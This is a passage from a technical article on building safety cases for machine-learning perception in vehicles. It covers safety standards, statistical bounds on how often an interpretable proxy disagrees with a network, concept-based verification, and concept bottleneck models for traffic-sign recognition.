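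A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs without any component breaking down, such as when a camera system misreads an unusual scene. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) explains that under this standard a manufacturer must argue that wrong outputs from a machine learning component won't lead to hazardous behaviour.

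The most specific document for cars is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which applies to series-production vehicles. It was published in December 2024, two years after Schwalbe's thesis. ISO describes it as a set of safety-related properties that manufacturers can use to build an argument, and states that it doesn't focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. No explanation technique appears in that description, so a manufacturer who wants to use a proxy should expect to justify it in the safety case.

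The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published non-binding guidance on machine learning in 2024. It calls for explanations for developers and investigators, as well as for pilots and other users during operation. Proxies would suit developers and investigators better, because a pilot has no time to study a rule set.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to ensure that users can interpret the output, but it doesn't prescribe a technique for this. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most of these duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to the EU's separate vehicle and aviation rules.

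### When a result about the proxy carries over

Suppose a safety requirement for the Picasso task is that the network must never answer "face" when the nose is below the mouth. An engineer proves that the proxy meets this requirement and wants to know what the proof implies about the network.

Consider an image on which the network f breaks the requirement. If the proxy p gives the same answer, then the proxy breaks it too. If not, the two disagree. Every violation by the network falls into one of these groups, so

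P(f violates) ≤ P(p violates) + P(p(x) ≠ f(x))

All three probabilities must refer to the same distribution of inputs, so a disagreement rate measured in daylight can't be used to bound the violation rate at night. The requirement must also depend only on the image and the answer, so the inequality doesn't apply to claims about reasons, such as "the network relies on the nose".

The rule for VGG16 accepts an image as a face only if the nose is above the mouth, but it gets these positions from the concept detectors. If the detectors swap the nose and mouth, the proxy can classify a scrambled image as a face without breaking its rule. P(p violates) is therefore not necessarily zero and can be as high as the share of images in which the detectors get the order wrong. A proof about the readable rule excludes only the errors that arise after the detectors.

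The rule and VGG16 disagreed on 8 of 1,998 images, or 0.40 percent. The true rate could be higher, because another sample might contain more disagreements. The usual one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the rate δ at which a sample of this size would contain eight or fewer disagreements only 5 percent of the time:

Σ C(1998, i) δⁱ (1 − δ)^(1998 − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to 8

The resulting bound is about 0.72 percent. If all eight disagreements were among the 1,898 images that the rule learner hadn't used, it would be 0.76 percent. With the 0.72 percent bound, if the detectors got the order of nose and mouth wrong in at most 0.5 percent of images, the network would break the requirement in at most about 1.2 percent. The calculation treats the images as independent draws, which is doubtful for Picasso because all its faces come from one collection of photographs.

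If a dangerous situation appears in 1 percent of all images, the network could fail in 72 percent of those images and still have an overall disagreement rate of 0.72 percent. An assessor would need a separate bound for each such situation, and enough images of each to establish it.

An engineer with labelled images could skip the proxy and count the network's violations directly, which is simpler and avoids adding two error rates. But the proxy has two advantages. First, comparing the proxy's answers with the network's requires no labels, so the engineer can use far more images, although measuring the detectors' errors still requires labelled ones. Second, one disagreement bound covers every requirement on the network's answers. If the engineer tested 100 requirements separately, each with 95 percent confidence, some of the 100 bounds would probably be wrong.

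### How many images a strong claim needs

The best possible result is a sample with no disagreements at all. If the true rate were δ, the chance of seeing none in n independent images would be (1 − δ)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ) ≈ 3 / δ

A few disagreements make the required sample much larger:

| Bound on the disagreement rate | Images needed with no disagreements | Images needed with eight disagreements |
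|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 1,440 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 14,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 14.4 million |

More images wouldn't help the rule for VGG16 reach a disagreement rate of one in a million. If its true rate is near 0.4 percent, three million images would contain about 12,000 disagreements, so the engineer would need a better proxy.

ISO 26262 sets a numerical target for random hardware faults. It ranks hazards in four levels, from A to D, according to how likely and severe the harm is and how well people can avoid it. At level D, random hardware faults should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. This target covers events such as a failed memory chip, but not a wrong rule that a network has learned, which is a systematic fault present in every car that runs the network. For systematic faults, the standard relies on development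 methods and verification instead of a failure rate.

The hardware target still gives a sense of scale. A network that processes ten images per second gives 36,000 answers per hour. With a disagreement rate of one in a million, the proxy and network would disagree about once every 28 hours. Most disagreements would be harmless, and many would come in clusters because successive video images are similar. But if each one counted as a dangerous failure, meeting the hardware target would require a disagreement rate below about 3 in 10 trillion. To demonstrate this by sampling, the engineer would need roughly 11 trillion independent images without a single disagreement.

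### A proof for every input in a region

A mathematical proof could cover rare inputs that never appear in a sample. Suppose an engineer could prove that, for every input x in a region R and every class k,

|fₖ(x) − pₖ(x)| ≤ ε

where fₖ and pₖ are the scores that the network and the proxy give to class k. If the proxy's score for the safe answer is always more than 2ε above its score for the unsafe one, the network must also prefer the safe answer everywhere in R. With ε = 0.1 and proxy scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the network's scores are at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. With proxy scores of 0.55 and 0.45, the network could give 0.45 and 0.55, so the proof would fail.

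A rule that outputs only yes or no has no proxy scores to compare, so the engineer would have to prove that the network's confidence is on the correct side of 0.5 for every input in the region.

Such a proof is hard because a deep network combines millions of weights through many nonlinear steps. The proxy r(c(g(x))) and the network h(g(x)) share the lower layers g, so an engineer could leave g out and compare r(c(a)) with h(a) for all activations a in some region. This would hardly help with the Picasso rules, because their detectors read fairly early layers, so h still contains most of the network. The positions that the program computes from the masks also jump suddenly, for example when a stray patch grows one pixel larger than the real nose.

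Leaving out g also makes it hard to choose the region of activations the proof should cover, because nobody has an exact description of the activations that real images produce. If the region is too small, the proof misses some real images. If it is too large, the proof may fail because of activations that no image could cause.

Even a successful proof of this kind would be about detector outputs. It might show that the network never outputs "face" when the nose detector activates lower in the image than the mouth detector. To reach a conclusion about noses and mouths, the engineer would also have to prove that the detectors are correct for every image in the region. No formula defines a nose in terms of pixels, so engineers can only test the detectors on labelled images, and the limits of sampling apply again.

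### Verifying a network through concepts

One can prove statements about concepts without fitting a proxy. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) did this in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* for a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, including trucks, cars and planes. Their requirements have the form "if the network predicts 'truck', wheels must be more strongly present than wings".

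They took the meaning of each concept from CLIP. For "metallic", they averaged CLIP's representations of phrases such as "a photo of a metallic object" to get a vector q. They then fitted a matrix M and a vector d to convert the network's last 512 activations, a, into CLIP's representation of the same image. The strength of a concept is

strength = cos(Ma + d, q)

A solver searches a region of activations for a point that the network classifies as "truck" but where the concept "wings" is stronger than the concept "wheels". If no such point exists, the requirement holds throughout the region. The search takes seconds because all the conditions are linear. The network's last step is a weighted sum, and the length of the vector Ma + d cancels out when the solver compares two concepts.

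The result depends heavily on which region of activations the solver checks. Suppose there are only two activations, a₁ and a₂. The network answers "truck" if a₁ ≥ a₂, and the strength of wheels minus that of wings has the same sign as 3a₁ − a₂ − 1. If both activations can range from 0 to 1, the solver finds a counterexample at (0.2, 0.1), where the answer is "truck" but the expression equals −0.5. If a₁ must also be at least 0.6, the expression is at least 0.2 whenever the answer is "truck", so the requirement holds.

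Mangal and colleagues first tested their properties over a box that ran from the lowest to the highest value of each activation among images the network had classified as trucks. They found violations, many of which they attributed to activations that don't correspond to realistic images. The violations were smaller when they used only correctly classified images, and smaller still when they divided the trucks into 11 boxes. Two of these boxes had no violations, but each contained only one valid input. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

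The concept values are another weak point. Mangal and colleagues checked how often 522 candidate requirements held on test images of the relevant class. Most of those for trucks and cars held consistently, which suggests that the concepts were meaningful, but this is statistical evidence, not proof. The conversion to CLIP's representation was also imperfect, with an R² of 0.79. In one case, the network misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph correctly but classified the converted activations as "ship". The conversion had preserved the network's mistake, which is useful for studying the network, but the case also shows that converted activations can differ from CLIP's own encoding of an image.

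This method's advantage over a proxy is that the proof is about the network's own last layer, so there is no disagreement rate to add. The proof still can't show that "wheels" corresponds to wheels in the photograph. It also covers only the final step of the computation. Verifying a network with several nonlinear layers after the chosen activations would need a more powerful solver.

### Certifying a concept bottleneck model instead

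A manufacturer could also replace the opaque network with a concept bottleneck model, which computes its answer from named concepts. Costa de Araujo and colleagues examined this option for a system that hands control back to the driver when it detects a roadwork sign. One network checks a photograph of a sign for 43 concepts, such as "triangular", "red border" and "construction site". A smaller network then receives only a yes or no for each concept, which limits concept leakage, and chooses one of 43 types of sign.

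This design allows more specific safety requirements. The engineer can set a target for the share of roadwork signs the system must recognise, and separate targets for recognising the white background, the red border, the triangle and the symbol. Costa de Araujo and colleagues link these requirements to an existing safety case template and argue that the model strengthens the template's claims about specification, design, tested performance and operation.

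The readable layer made the model less accurate. Across 50 training runs, its average accuracy was 97.34 percent, compared with 99.06 percent for an ordinary network, so it made almost three times as many errors. Costa de Araujo and colleagues suggest that better tuning could narrow the gap.

For one trained model, they compared errors in the concepts with errors in the final answer:

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
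|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | 12,288 | 57 |
| Wrong sign | 0 | 285 |

Costa de Araujo and colleagues take the zero errors as evidence that the model is coherent, but this evidence is weaker than the 12,288 images suggest. Each type of sign has one correct list of concepts, so the smaller network can receive at most 43 different inputs when all the concepts are correct. The result shows only that it handles these 43 inputs properly, which an engineer could have checked without any photographs. All the remaining risk is in the network that identifies the concepts in each image, which Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge is still a black box.

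The paper also proposes rules for catching errors while the car is driving. For example, a sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape. These rules would have flagged a priority sign for which the model recognised neither a main colour nor a shape. But they would have missed the most dangerous error the paper describes, in which the best model overlooked the construction symbol on a roadwork sign and read it as a yield sign. A yield sign is white, triangular and red-bordered, so that reading breaks none of the rules.

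The same example shows a problem with the severity measure, which counts how many concepts are wrong. The missed roadwork sign scores 1, while a badly blurred warning about ice scores 7. The count helps find poor images, but it doesn't measure danger.

The bottleneck model and the proxy leave an assessor with different gaps to fill:

| Step in the argument | Proxy | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
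| The rules are sensible | People read the proxy | People read or test the final stage |
| The system in the car follows the rules | Engineers measure disagreements and test interventions | True by design |
| The concepts mean what their names suggest | Engineers test the detectors | Engineers test the concept network |
| Cost to the system in the car | None | Lower accuracy in the traffic sign test |

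A bottleneck model makes the safety argument shorter because the system in the car follows the readable rules by design. That is a strong reason to prefer such a model when the concepts are easy to list, as they are for traffic signs. Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect much more difficulty with pedestrians, whose defining features are harder to specify. If the bottleneck model missed more pedestrians, the shorter argument would not make up for the extra danger.

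### A proxy as supporting evidence

The best argument for including a proxy is that its rules can suggest tests that expose faults in the network. Because these tests run on the network itself, any failure they find is real even if the proxy's fidelity is poor. Engineers can then correct the fault or restrict where the car may drive.

Houben and colleagues point out that most safety mechanisms deal with only one kind of weakness, so the safety argument for a complex system will often need several. A proxy can help show whether a network relies on the background of an image, which accuracy on a test set can't show and a test with added noise may not. Since a proxy leaves the network unchanged, an engineer can add it to a safety case without making the car any less safe.

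Sensible-looking proxy rules don't prove that the network is safe, even if the manufacturer presents them as proof. A proxy can miss faults, as in the umbrella example, and it isn't an independent check because it shares the network's lower layers. If fog removes every trace of a pedestrian from the activations, both will output "no person". Their agreement will count as high fidelity, although both are wrong.

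The evidence is also valid only until the network is next updated. Schwalbe notes that further training can change a network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the new data, so engineers have to verify the whole network again. After every update, they would need to retest the detectors, fit a new proxy and compare it with the network again.

A manufacturer should support any claim about how often the network fails with direct tests of the network, and use the proxy to decide what else to test. For VGG16 on the Picasso images, the safety case could include the 0.72 percent disagreement bound, the detectors' error rates, and the results of testing each suspicious condition on the network itself. The manufacturer could not claim that VGG16 recognises a face by checking that the nose is above the mouth unless engineers had moved those parts and confirmed that the network responds as the rule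 predicts.
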